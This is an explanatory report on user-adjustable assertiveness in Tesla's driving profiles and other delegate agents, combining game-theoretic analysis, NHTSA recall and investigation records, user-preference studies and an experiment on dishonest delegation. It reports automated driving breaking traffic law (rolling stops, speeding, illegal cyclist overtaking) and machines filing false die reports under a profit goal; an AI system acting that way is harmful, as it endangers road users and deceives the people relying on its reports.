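# User-adjustable assertiveness in cars and AI agents, and its collective effects

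## What an assertiveness setting is and which games it enters

Some cars and computer programs that act for people have user-adjustable assertiveness, which lets the owner choose how hard the machine competes with others. Tesla's driving profiles, for example, offer calm and hurried ways of driving, and a user can tell an auction-bidding program how high to go. One person's choice makes little difference to anyone else. When many people choose, their settings affect one another, and everyone may end up worse off, better off, or about as well off as if nobody had the control. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the usual tool for working out which outcome to expect.

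A *delegate agent* is a car or program that deals with others on a user's behalf. Its *assertiveness setting* lets the user change how readily it insists instead of giving way. A *contest* is an interaction in which two or more parties want the same gap, good or place and not all can have it first. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) similarly counts two vehicles as interacting when both intend to occupy the same piece of road at the same time in the near future.

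In the everyday case of merging, a car comes down a motorway ramp while another is already in the lane, and the setting determines how small a gap the first car will take. In bidding, a program tries to buy a second-hand bicycle in an online auction, and the setting determines how high it will bid before dropping out. In a queue, a program watches a clinic's booking page for a cancelled appointment, and the setting determines how often it checks.

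Engineers often reduce assertiveness to a single number. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025), simulated drivers differ in their time headway, the number of seconds they keep behind the car in front. Aggressive drivers keep a shorter headway than conservative ones. *TGLD* (2025), a study of lane changing, uses a style factor between 0 and 1, with 0.7 for an aggressive driver, 0.5 for a normal one and 0.3 for a defensive one. In both studies the number describes the human drivers that a self-driving car interacts with, but a carmaker could put a similar setting on the dashboard of the self-driving car itself.

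### Users choose first, agents play later

The user picks a setting in advance, perhaps weeks ahead. The agent then plays out each contest with other agents or people under that setting, usually too fast for the user to step in. This creates two games. In the lower game, agents compete for goods or gaps in traffic. In the upper game, the *settings game*, users choose the settings, and their payoffs depend on how their agents then fare. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) models this upper game formally and calls it the meta-game.

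An experiment illustrates the two levels. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021), participants faced a group game in which members must together reach a target or risk a loss. In one version, each participant first picked one of five artificial agents to play in their place, then watched the game. Some of the agents always contributed, one never did, and others adjusted their contributions to what they observed. The agents were labelled only with letters, so participants had to choose by behaviour. Groups that delegated reached the target more often, but most participants said afterwards that they would rather play themselves, possibly because the gains were so unequal. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) review experiments of this type in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* and conclude that delegating seems to work as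 a commitment, because it keeps people from changing course during the game when others disappoint them.

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) asked who backs up when two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one. His general answer was that the power to constrain an opponent may come from the power to bind oneself. One way to bind oneself is to send an agent whose instructions are hard to change, provided the other side can see that they are. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, whose agent is authorized to pay at most $16,000. If the seller knows this, the agent gets the house for $16,000, unless the seller has already made an equally firm commitment to accept no less than $19,000.

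An assertiveness setting is a weaker commitment than that, because the user can change it later or take the wheel, and the driver in the next lane usually cannot see it. Schelling also considered commitments that the other side learns of too late. Suppose two bargainers commit themselves by letter, and each signs before the other's letter arrives. If each has promised something the other cannot accept, there is no sale. Two cars on hurried settings that meet at a ramp are in much the same position. A hidden setting cannot deter a particular opponent, but over many encounters it does change what other users expect.

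The lower game can be modelled as simultaneous or as sequential, with a leader who moves and a follower who responds. Li and colleagues measured which pattern real vehicles follow, using recorded trajectories from six datasets. Among 225 merges in one dataset, the two vehicles changed speed within 0.4 seconds of each other in 59 per cent of cases and one after the other in 37 per cent. In the remaining 4 per cent, only one vehicle changed speed. No single game therefore fits all traffic, even without a user-adjustable setting.

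### One slot, worked through

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone. It need not be a good outcome. An *externality* is a harm or benefit that one user's choice causes for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry retells the textbook case of a shared pasture, where each herdsman keeps all the income from an extra cow but everybody bears the damage to the grass.

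Suppose two agents arrive at the same slot in traffic, and taking it is worth V = 4 seconds. Each user has set their agent to either insist or yield.

- Two yielders share the slot fairly over many encounters, for 2 seconds each.
- An insister who meets a yielder gets 4 seconds, and the yielder gets 0.
- Two insisters clash. One of them gets the slot and the other loses C seconds, with even odds, so each expects (V − C)/2.

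This is the hawk-dove game, also called *chicken*, in which each side wants to insist if the other yields and to yield if the other insists. It goes back to *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, in which Maynard Smith and Price (1973) studied why animals of the same species seldom injure each other seriously when they fight. The common explanation was that restraint is good for the species. They showed that it also benefits the individual animal, so a population can show restraint without any goodwill.

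Let p be the share of users who insist, and let opponents meet at random. An insister expects p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V, and a yielder expects (1 − p)V/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain from insisting:

(V − pC)/2

The gain shrinks as more users insist, and it reaches zero at p = V/C.

Suppose C = 16, so that a clash is severe. If only one user in ten insists, insisters average 3 seconds and yielders 1.8, so some yielders have a reason to switch. If half of all users insist, insisters average −1 and yielders 1, so some insisters have a reason to switch. The averages are equal when a quarter of users insist (4/16), and everybody then averages 1.5 seconds. If everybody yielded, the average would be 2 seconds, and clashes account for the half-second difference. The externality behind this loss is large, since a user who switches from yielding to insisting takes 2 seconds from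 an opponent who yields and 10 from an opponent who insists.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) uses the same payoffs and gives this mixture as the game's only equilibrium. That holds when nothing distinguishes the two parties. If a road sign distinguishes them, "the car on the main road insists, the car on the ramp yields" is also an equilibrium. The car on the ramp gets 0 by yielding but would get −6 by insisting. The cars never clash, and their average payoff is back at 2.

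What happens when clashes get cheaper? One might expect everyone to be better off.

| Cost of a clash, C (seconds) | Users who insist | Encounters that end in a clash | Average payoff (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | a quarter | 1 in 16 | 1.5 |
| 8 | half | 1 in 4 | 1 |
| 4 | all | all | 0 |
| 2 | all | all | 1 |
| 0 | all | all | 2 |

Reducing the damage of a clash from 16 to 8 doubles the share of insisters, quadruples the number of clashes, and lowers the average to 1. The average keeps falling until the damage equals the value of the slot. Below that point everyone already insists, so reducing the damage further cannot cause more clashes, and the average recovers.

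At C = 2 the contest also becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does best by insisting whatever the other does, yet all are worse off when all insist than when all yield. Insisting rather than yielding gets a side 4 instead of 2 against a yielder, and 1 instead of 0 against an insister. All therefore insist and get 1, though all would get 2 if all yielded.

Automatic emergency braking is an obvious example of a technology that could make clashes less harmful. If emergency braking on both cars can reliably turn a collision into a jolt and a short delay, a failed attempt to push in does less harm, and more users may choose to push in. The arithmetic shows only that this effect is possible, and it would take data from real roads to show whether it has happened. The arithmetic also assumes that users notice how well their settings work and care only about their own time, and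 that C covers everything they dislike about a clash, including fear.

### Games in which restraint spreads

In a *stag hunt*, cooperating is worthwhile only if enough others cooperate too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are Nash equilibria. A hunter can expect to do better with stag only if they think the chance that the other will join them is above three quarters. A driving mode that leaves generous gaps could work like this, if the gaps smooth traffic when most cars leave them but only let others cut in when few do. Users could then be stuck in the worse equilibrium, where few cars leave gaps, even though nobody would gain by abandoning the better one.

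In chicken, a user's best response to a more aggressive rival is to ease off, so economists would call the users' settings *strategic substitutes*. In the stag hunt, the best response is to become more aggressive too, which makes the settings *strategic complements*. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer showed in *Multimarket Oligopoly* that this distinction helps determine whether a firm's aggressive move in one market benefits or harms it strategically in another.

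The same distinction matters for delegation. *Organizational design* (2010) describes a line of economic models with the same two levels as the settings game. A firm's owners first fix their managers' pay or the firm's structure, which commits the firm to more or less aggression, and the managers then compete. In the standard models, when firms compete by choosing quantities, owners do best with managers who are more aggressive than profit alone would make them, because the rival responds by producing less. When firms compete on price, owners do best with softer managers, because the rival then keeps its prices up too. A user who understands the contest may therefore turn the setting down out of self-interest.

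### What counts as an arms race

In this report, a spread of aggressive settings counts as an arms race only if each user's higher setting makes others raise theirs and this leaves everyone worse off. The clinic's booking page could produce one. If one program checks for cancelled appointments every ten seconds, a rival has to check every five to have a good chance of getting one, and then the first has to check every two. The number of appointments stays the same, and the page gets slower for everyone.

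In an arms race, users raise their settings in response to others, and all of them lose by it. A stable mix of insisters and yielders does not fit this description. With C = 16, a rise in the number of insisters gives the others a reason to yield, and the share of insisters drifts back to a quarter. The prisoner's dilemma at C = 2 has a bad outcome, but it is not an arms race either. Insisting gains 2 seconds against a yielder and only 1 against an insister, so nobody insists *because* others do. A count of users on the most aggressive setting therefore cannot establish an arms race without evidence of why they raised their settings and whether all of them lost by it.

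### Whose setting should it be?

A user who picks a setting knows things nobody else does, such as how late they are or how much the bicycle is worth to them, but has little reason to consider the time other people lose. Removing the control and making every agent polite could invite exploitation. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which people cooperated less with artificial agents than with other people and were keen to exploit the agents. They warn that such exploitation may become the norm if rules require AI systems to cooperate with every individual user. It is an open question whether the setting should belong to the user, the company that makes the agent, or a public authority that limits the range, and the answer may differ between a motorway ramp and an auction.

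## Tesla's driving profiles on public roads

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and changes lanes. It is a "Level 2" system, so a person must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. The driver can choose among several profiles, from timid to pushy. These profiles are probably the best-known assertiveness setting on public roads, and their history shows which parts of a car's assertiveness a regulator has been willing to act on.

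### From lane changes to rolling stops

In 2018, Tesla first tried a profile named "Mad Max", after the films about lawless car chases. According to Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny*, it was part of Tesla's early Autopilot software and was supposed to change lanes faster and handle traffic more assertively.

A later set of profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, covered more of the driving. According to Tesla's descriptions, quoted by InsideEVs, Chill kept a larger distance from the car in front and made fewer lane changes to gain speed. Average kept a medium distance and Assertive a smaller one, and both could make rolling stops, in which the car moves slowly past a stop sign without stopping. InsideEVs added that the differences were hard to notice in normal driving. Not Tesla App's *Tesla to Add New ‘Hurry’ Mode to FSD Driving Profiles* likewise found little difference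 between the profiles except in following distance.

The rolling stop led to a recall. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, Tesla counted 53,822 affected vehicles. It had released the function on October 20, 2020. A car would roll through an intersection at up to 5.6 mph only if all of these conditions held:

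- the driver had enabled the function in the profile settings
- every road into the intersection had a stop sign
- the car was already travelling below 5.6 mph
- it detected no relevant moving cars nearby
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby
- visibility was sufficient
- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less

Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on January 20 to disable the rolling-stop function through a software update. It knew of no related collisions or injuries. Claims Journal (2022) reported that the function appeared to break state laws that require a full stop, and that drivers had to opt in to it by choosing the "Assertive" mode. InsideEVs reported that the "Average" mode also allowed it.

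Under these conditions, the car rolled through a stop sign only when it detected nobody to compete with. The user saved a second or two, and the risk fell mainly on anyone the cameras had missed. Following distance and lane changes, where the car does compete with other drivers, stayed adjustable after the recall, probably partly because the law clearly requires a full stop at a stop sign but doesn't clearly distinguish a confident lane change from a rude one.

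Tesla later renamed the Assertive profile "Hurry". The website Not a Tesla App wondered whether the company was trying to avoid trouble with NHTSA, and could not tell whether the car would behave differently. In April 2025, Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, listed Chill, Standard (the default) and Hurry. A separate control let the driver choose the percentage by which the car could exceed the detected speed limit.

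### From Sloth to Mad Max

Version 14 of the software came out in October 2025 with a slow profile, Sloth. About a week later, Electrek reported, Tesla brought back Mad Max, the fastest profile. There are now five profiles, and Tesla defines each in one line. The table combines the definitions in Tesla's later manual with the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*.

| Profile | Speed | Lanes |
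|---|---|---|
| Sloth | At or below the speed limit | More conservative choice of lane than Chill |
| Chill | Not defined | Slower lanes, minimal lane changes |
| Standard | Normal, adjusted to the flow of traffic | Not defined |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent lane changes than Hurry |

These definitions do not mention following distance, which had been the main difference between the older profiles, or how small a gap the car will accept when it changes lanes. A Mad Max car might change lanes twice as often as a Standard car but wait for equally large gaps, or it might also accept smaller ones. For a driver who has to brake when the car moves over, the size of the gap matters more than the number of lane changes.

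Reports conflict on whether Tesla's Mad Max profile obeys stop signs. Notebookcheck reported that it raises the top speed on highways to 85 mph but still stops fully at every stop sign and changes lanes without cutting other drivers off. Insurance Business described social media clips of cars in Mad Max mode driving well above the limit and rolling through stop signs. Such clips are weak evidence of how often this happens, since people post the striking ones, but a few real examples would be enough to disprove the claim that the cars stop fully at every sign.

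In the same release, the scroll wheel on the steering wheel began switching between profiles instead of adjusting the exact speed offset. Tesla wrote in the notes that profiles now have a stronger effect: "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed." A driver who uses the wheel to go only a little faster therefore gets more lane changes too.

According to Tesla's manual, the car starts each drive in the profile the driver last selected. Someone who chooses Mad Max to catch a flight will start the trip home in it unless they choose a calmer one first.

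Tesla sets the default profile and decides which profiles drivers can choose. The default in the manual has changed from Standard to Sloth, and Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) dates a slower default for new owners to January 2026. When version 14 reached Australia in June 2026, The Driven found four profiles on the scroll wheel, from Sloth to Hurry, without Mad Max.

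### Tesla's case for the profiles

Tesla has defended the profiles briefly, mostly in release notes and on social media. In the version 14 notes, reprinted by Electrek (2025), the company wrote that it had added a profile to "further customize driving style preference". Notebookcheck quoted Tesla's head of AI as saying that Mad Max is for "when you’re late to your flight, or to pick your kid from school". When the Reuters reporter Shepardson asked about NHTSA's interest in the mode, Tesla did not reply directly. It reposted a user's message that praised the way Mad Max weaves through traffic and ended, "If you are running late, this is the mode for you."

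There is a reasonable argument for letting drivers choose how assertively the car drives, since only they know how much saving a minute matters on a given trip. Notebookcheck reported that regular users had long wanted a more assertive car that drives the way people in a hurry do. If a timid profile annoys drivers, some will switch the system off and rush while driving themselves, which may not be safer for anyone else.

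But the argument concerns only the user's time. A driver who is late for a flight has a good reason to want the gap, but the driver in the next lane may be late for a flight too. The gap goes to the driver who selected Mad Max, who may not be the one who needs it most.

### What the regulator asked, and what it left out

In October 2025 NHTSA said it had contacted Tesla to gather information about its Mad Max mode, after drivers reported on social media that cars using it could exceed posted speed limits. According to Shepardson, the agency also told reporters that the driver alone is responsible for how the car is driven and for any traffic law it breaks.

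People often mention this request together with a much larger investigation that NHTSA had opened earlier the same month. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the investigation on October 7, estimates that 2,882,566 vehicles had the system. It lists 58 reports of traffic violations with FSD engaged, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and no deaths. In most of the reports, cars ran red lights or moved into lanes of oncoming traffic. Six of the red-light cases ended in a crash with other vehicles, and several happened at a single intersection in Joppa, Maryland. Drivers sometimes had little notice before their car moved into an oncoming lane.

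Tesla released the new Mad Max after the investigation began, so none of those 58 reports can be about it. The reports also look more like errors than assertiveness. Drivers don't choose a profile to drive on the wrong side of the road, and a car that stops at a red light and then starts again before it turns green isn't competing for a gap in traffic.

In a letter to Tesla on December 3, 2025, NHTSA (2025) cited 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. It defined the alleged defect as failing to respond properly to signals, signs and lane markings, or failing to warn the driver in time. Its list of examples does not include speeding. For each incident, the agency requested 33 items of data, including the software version, the mileage, and whether the owner had bought the system or was on a free trial. These items do not include the driving profile, although the vehicle logs that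 NHTSA also requested might contain it.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) extended Tesla's deadline for answering most of the questions from January 19 to February 23, 2026. Tesla had explained that a keyword search left 8,313 records for its staff to read, at about 300 a day, and that it could then analyse roughly ten incidents a week.

The traffic-violation investigation was still open in March 2026, according to Electrek, as were two other federal inquiries into FSD or Tesla's crash reporting. That month NHTSA upgraded an older investigation of FSD, about crashes in poor visibility, to a more advanced stage. The agency does not appear to have announced an upgrade or closure of the traffic-violation case since then. Two years may pass between a profile's release and any finding about it, and Tesla can change the profile overnight in the meantime.

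### Speeding tickets and a test in Brussels

In August 2026, TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'* described a video from the police in Parker, Colorado, who had stopped a Tesla doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The headline is the driver's excuse. The police replied, "Driver assistance technology does not replace the driver." Neither remark identifies the driving profile, so the case is evidence that police hold the driver responsible for the speed, but not of how the Mad Max profile drives.

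A Belgian road-safety group, johanna.be, ran a more careful test and recorded which profile it used. The group drove one Model 3 for about 400 km around Brussels over three days in July, according to Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* (2026). It used the Standard profile, which is in the middle of the range, with the speed offset at zero. With that profile, this is the closest a driver can come to telling the car to obey the limit.

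The car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 road segments with a 30 km/h limit and in 5 of 12 residential zones with a 20 km/h limit. On about 90 per cent of the 30 km/h segments, it showed the driver a limit that was too high. Sometimes it briefly showed the correct 30 km/h sign and then went back to 50.

The group also drove on cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids drivers to overtake cyclists. The car repeatedly tried to overtake them, and the supervising driver had to stop several attempts. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, adds that the car did not show the correct speed limit on any of the six cycle streets. The headline exaggerates the findings, since the group also found that the car was usually courteous to pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way to them.

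The summary by johanna.be, *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), gives an average speed of 44 km/h for the segments where the car broke the 30 km/h limit, and adds that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is almost six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h. Carscoops specifies that 44 km/h is the average of the highest speeds on those segments. The risk comparison therefore applies to the car's highest speed on each segment, not its cruising speed.

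The test covered one car with one software version, so it cannot establish how often the whole fleet speeds. It does show that a moderate profile doesn't guarantee legal driving. The errors in the displayed limit also suggest a problem that choosing a less assertive profile may not fix. Sloth is meant to keep the car at or below the speed limit, but if the software mistakes a 30 km/h street for a 50 km/h street, the car may still speed.

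Johanna.be sent its report to the Dutch and Belgian authorities and asked them to review their approvals. By November, according to Landymore, around a dozen European countries had provisionally approved the system, and Tesla had agreed to call it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe.

### Who gains and who pays

Suppose a driver has 20 miles of open highway ahead with a limit of 65 mph, and the car drives at 85 mph, the reported maximum for the Mad Max profile. The driver saves a little over four minutes compared with driving at the limit. The car also has about 70 per cent more kinetic energy in any collision, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. The driver accepts that risk to save time, but people in other cars bear part of it without saving any time or having a say in the profile.

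Holding the driver responsible brings some of this cost back to the person who chose the profile. The one-slot example from the previous section gives an idea of how far it could go. There the slot was worth 4 seconds, a clash cost 16, and a quarter of users insisted. Suppose that insisting also carries a penalty, such as the occasional fine, which users count as a loss of 1 second per encounter on average. The gain from insisting becomes

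(V − pC)/2 − 1

and it reaches zero when p is one eighth. The penalty halves the share of insisters and cuts clashes from 1 encounter in 16 to 1 in 64.

That works only if the penalty falls on the behaviour that does the harm. A radar gun can catch a car going 64 in a 45 mph zone, but not a series of legal lane changes that each make another driver brake. Legal responsibility therefore discourages Mad Max's speeding but barely discourages its lane changes.

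Insurance could cover some of the rest if insurers charged more for aggressive profiles. To do so, they would need to know which profile each customer uses and how that profile currently drives. A claims manager at a reinsurance group complained to Insurance Business that driving behaviour is no longer fixed when it depends on software updates that arrive overnight.

### No crash figures by profile

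No published data appear to separate crashes or effects on traffic by profile. In its crash-rate dashboard, *Article 39*, Tesla splits fleet-wide figures by road type, time period, and whether FSD or a person was driving, but not by profile. Tesla acknowledges that these comparisons do not control for congestion, weather, time of day or how difficult the driving was.

Outsiders cannot easily supply the missing information. US carmakers must report crashes that happen within 30 seconds of a Level 2 system being in use, but Lambert (2026) found in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that Tesla redacts parts of its reports. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics.

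Even a simple table of crashes by profile could mislead. People presumably choose Mad Max when they are late, and perhaps more often on fast roads, so its crash rate would reflect those trips as well as the profile. A better comparison is between owners who took delivery shortly before and shortly after the default for new owners became slower. They should be similar people on similar roads, so a difference in their crash rates would be some evidence of the effect of the setting itself. Tesla could make this comparison if it records which profile was on.

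### One setting for a whole fleet

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, does not let riders choose a driving profile. The company decides how its cars drive, and during 2025 it made the whole fleet more assertive.

A company that runs a driverless fleet has different incentives from a Tesla owner, because when two of its cars want the same gap, it bears the delay to both. In the one-slot example, a company that owned every car would set them all to yield, since it would lose 16 seconds in each clash and gain nothing it would not have had anyway. A real fleet mostly meets other people's cars, so this incentive to yield is weak until the fleet makes up a large part of the traffic. Regulators have no driver to hold responsible, but they can watch a single company more easily than millions of owners who choose their own profiles with a scroll wheel.

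A petition to NHTSA alleges that vehicles in Tesla's own Robotaxi service exceed the speed limit in active school zones. If the allegation is true, company control does not by itself keep cars within the limit. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), dated October 9, shows that the agency has opened a review of the petition but has not yet decided whether to investigate. The petition concerns about 1,000 vehicles and is based on a handful of reports, three of them social media videos, with no crashes reported.

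## Which settings people choose

An assertive setting harms other people only if users choose it. In most driving-simulator studies, people favour a fairly calm car, but on real commutes drivers mostly picked the shortest following distance available. Experiments outside driving show that the design of the control can also change what most people choose.

### Calmer than their own driving

Engineers often assume that people want an automated car to copy their own driving. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students, who drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode through parts of the same route in four automated cars. One copied the student's own driving, one copied another student's, one drove aggressively and one drove defensively. The researchers did not tell the students that one car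 would copy them, and they changed the scenery and smoothed out wobbles so that the students would not recognise their own driving.

The researchers scored every style for defensiveness, using measures such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at intersections. On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own. The difference was statistically significant in two of the four driving tasks: a left turn at traffic lights, and a lane change around a slow car while another car came up fast in the next lane. In an easier lane change, the students on average preferred a slightly more aggressive style than their own.

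The students were poor judges of how they drove. Depending on the task, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 per cent failed to identify which style was theirs. One student, after experiencing a copy of their own lane change, remarked that the car left more room than they would have. A driver who picks a "Standard" profile because they think they drive that way may therefore get a style quite different from their own.

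A larger survey had a similar result. In *The Roles of Driving Style and Initial Trust on Trust*, Chen, Huang and Zhang (2023) showed 204 drivers in China videos of an automated car handling six situations, either carefully or aggressively. In one, the car reached a junction without lights at the same moment as another car. The aggressive version accelerated through, and the careful version gave way. The drivers rated their trust in each version on a seven-point scale. Among careful drivers who already trusted automation, the careful car scored about 6 and the aggressive car about 4. Drivers who admitted to more traffic violations minded the aggressive car less, but they also trusted the careful one more, by about 1.3 points among those who already trusted automation. The survey measured trust rather than choice, and someone who thinks the careful car is safer may still select the fast one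 some days.

These averages also hide a minority who want more aggression. *MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns a person's driving style and produces a more aggressive or more cautious version of it. Twenty-four people tried it on a highway with light traffic, in a simulator that moves like a real car. More than 20 per cent preferred the aggressive version to a copy of their own driving, and more than 25 per cent preferred the cautious one. Conscientious people tended to favour caution. People who described themselves as fast drivers rated the aggressive version as more competent and more trustworthy than the copy, which suggests that they may not choose a calmer setting.

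Even a minority of insistent users can do harm. In the one-slot example with severe clashes, only a quarter of users insist, but everyone does worse on average than if all yielded.

### When users can adjust the details

In *Investigation of Graphical User Interfaces for Online Driving Style Customization*, Trende, Krefting and colleagues (2023) let eleven participants change the car's behaviour during two 15-minute rides on simulated rural roads. All eleven began by choosing "Relaxed", the middle of three preset styles, over "Defensive" and "Sport". This matched how they had described their own driving in a questionnaire.

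They then adjusted the settings on a touchscreen, changing each one about five times on average. The table compares the presets with the average final values from the more detailed of the two interfaces tested.

| Setting | Defensive | Relaxed | Sport | Users' final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time behind the car in front (seconds) | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Time gap at which overtaking starts (seconds) | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
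| Sharpness of the sideways movement (a software parameter) | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Distance before merging back (metres) | 30 | 20 | 10 | 15 |

No single preset matches how users overtook. They pulled out almost as early as the Defensive car, moved sideways as sharply as the Sport car, and merged back at a distance halfway between those of the Relaxed and Sport cars. Trende and colleagues say in their discussion that the merging distance increased, but their results show that it fell.

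The merging distance is the setting that matters most to other drivers, because it determines how closely the car cuts in front of the vehicle it has just passed. Users became more cautious about the car ahead, which they might hit, and less cautious about the one behind. This is only weak evidence, because there were just eleven users and their choices varied widely. If the pattern holds up, a drawback of finer controls is that users could be careful where they bear the risk and pushy where someone else does.

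### Following distances on real commutes

Adaptive cruise control keeps a chosen time gap behind the vehicle in front. This gap is an early and simple assertiveness setting, since a longer one leaves room for others to merge. For *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2011), Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues lent a car with this system to 16 members of the public, eight men and eight women, for their usual commutes around San Francisco Bay. The drivers could choose a gap of 1.1, 1.6 or 2.2 seconds.

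Over 173 commutes, the drivers used the shortest gap for more than half the time the system was on, and the longest for 31 per cent. The system reset to 2.2 seconds whenever a driver switched it on, and this default strongly influenced the drivers at first. On the first commute they spent 52 per cent of the time at 2.2 seconds, but by the third they spent most of it at 1.1. They also learned to change the default quickly. At the start of the first activation of a trip, a little over 10 per cent had the gap at 1.1 seconds, and by its end a little over 40 per cent did.

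Individual choices varied widely around the average. Five of the eight men almost always used the shortest gap, while three of the eight women favoured the longest.

The same drivers then tried a cooperative version, in which the car ahead sends data by radio so that the car behind can follow more closely. It offered gaps of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 seconds. The drivers spent 57 per cent of their following time at 0.6 seconds. Few of them kept the 1.1-second gap, which had been their favourite but was now the longest available.

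Many people may want the shortest gap they can get, whatever its length, or the drivers may have trusted the better, cooperative system to brake in time. The study cannot separate these explanations because the two menus shared only one setting, which was the longest available in the cooperative version. An experimenter also sat in the car, and the vehicle in front belonged to the research team.

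These choices don't necessarily show aggression. Nowakowski and colleagues found that the gaps people chose with ordinary adaptive cruise control were similar to those in congested highway traffic, so a driver who chose 1.1 seconds may just have been matching the surrounding cars. Shorter gaps can also let a road carry more cars. Still, the results weaken the idea that a cautious default is enough, because drivers who could change it with a button kept it for only about two days.

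The US Department of Transportation's later *Field Study on Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023), however, found that nearly 80 per cent of drivers in Virginia and Washington, D.C., were consistently comfortable with the gap the system provided at speeds from 25 to 65 mph. Drivers who are comfortable with a gap may still shorten it if they can.

### Choosing in advance

Someone who selects a driving profile before setting off decides under different conditions from someone who decides in traffic. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) describes a study by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch in which 1,225 volunteers chose between their own interest and the group's in computerised experiments. Those who programmed an automated vehicle in advance cooperated more than those who made the decisions as they went along.

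The choice was whether to save energy or run the air conditioning. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* gives the likely explanation. A driver who is hot at a stoplight reaches for the button, while a person planning ahead has no immediate discomfort to relieve and weighs the trade-off. The effect did not depend on how selfish participants considered themselves, and it persisted in an experiment where they could change their minds at any time. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reported that it also appeared in an abstract version of the dilemma without cars.

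The researchers had expected people to act more selfishly through a representative, as earlier work on human intermediaries had suggested. But their own previous experiments had already suggested that people would act more fairly. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four studies using negotiations and the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People made fairer decisions when an agent represented them than when they dealt with the other side directly.

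The experiments support the idea that planning ahead weakens the pull of an immediate reward, but they do not show that it would make people give up a gap in traffic. A driver who leaves the air conditioning off gives up some comfort for the environment but does not lose it to a rival, whereas a driver whose car waits at a ramp sees another car go first.

In the collective-risk experiment discussed earlier, groups that delegated reached their shared target more often. This experiment is closer to a contest because participants' payoffs depended on each other. Its journal version is *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022). Here, too, restraint had a reward that it lacks on the road, because anyone who chose a selfish agent risked losing money along with everyone else if the group missed its target.

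If choosing early does encourage restraint, the carmaker's placement of the control matters. A menu that drivers can open only when parked would prevent them from changing the setting when they are tempted to on the road. Tesla's scroll wheel lets them change the profile while driving. The experiment in which people could change their minds suggests that an early choice, if people make one, may still have some lasting influence.

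### A dial from accuracy to profit

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), each participant privately watched ten rolls of a die and reported the results. The researchers paid 1 cent for each reported one, 2 cents for each two, and so on up to 6 cents for each six. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

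In the first study, with 597 participants, some people reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them and gave it instructions through one of three kinds of control:

- explicit rules, with which the participant told the machine what to report for each of the six possible rolls
- training data, for which the participant picked one of three sets of example reports, showing either honesty, occasional cheating or constant sixes
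- a goal dial, which ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" with five notches in between

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | about 95 per cent |
| Machine with explicit rules | about 75 per cent |
| Machine with training data | about 50 per cent |
| Machine with a goal dial | about 15 per cent |

Everyone had the same opportunity to cheat and the same few cents to gain. Köbis and colleagues attribute the difference in cheating to the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest. Writing the rule "if the die shows one, report six" means spelling out a lie, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine without ever stating the lie.

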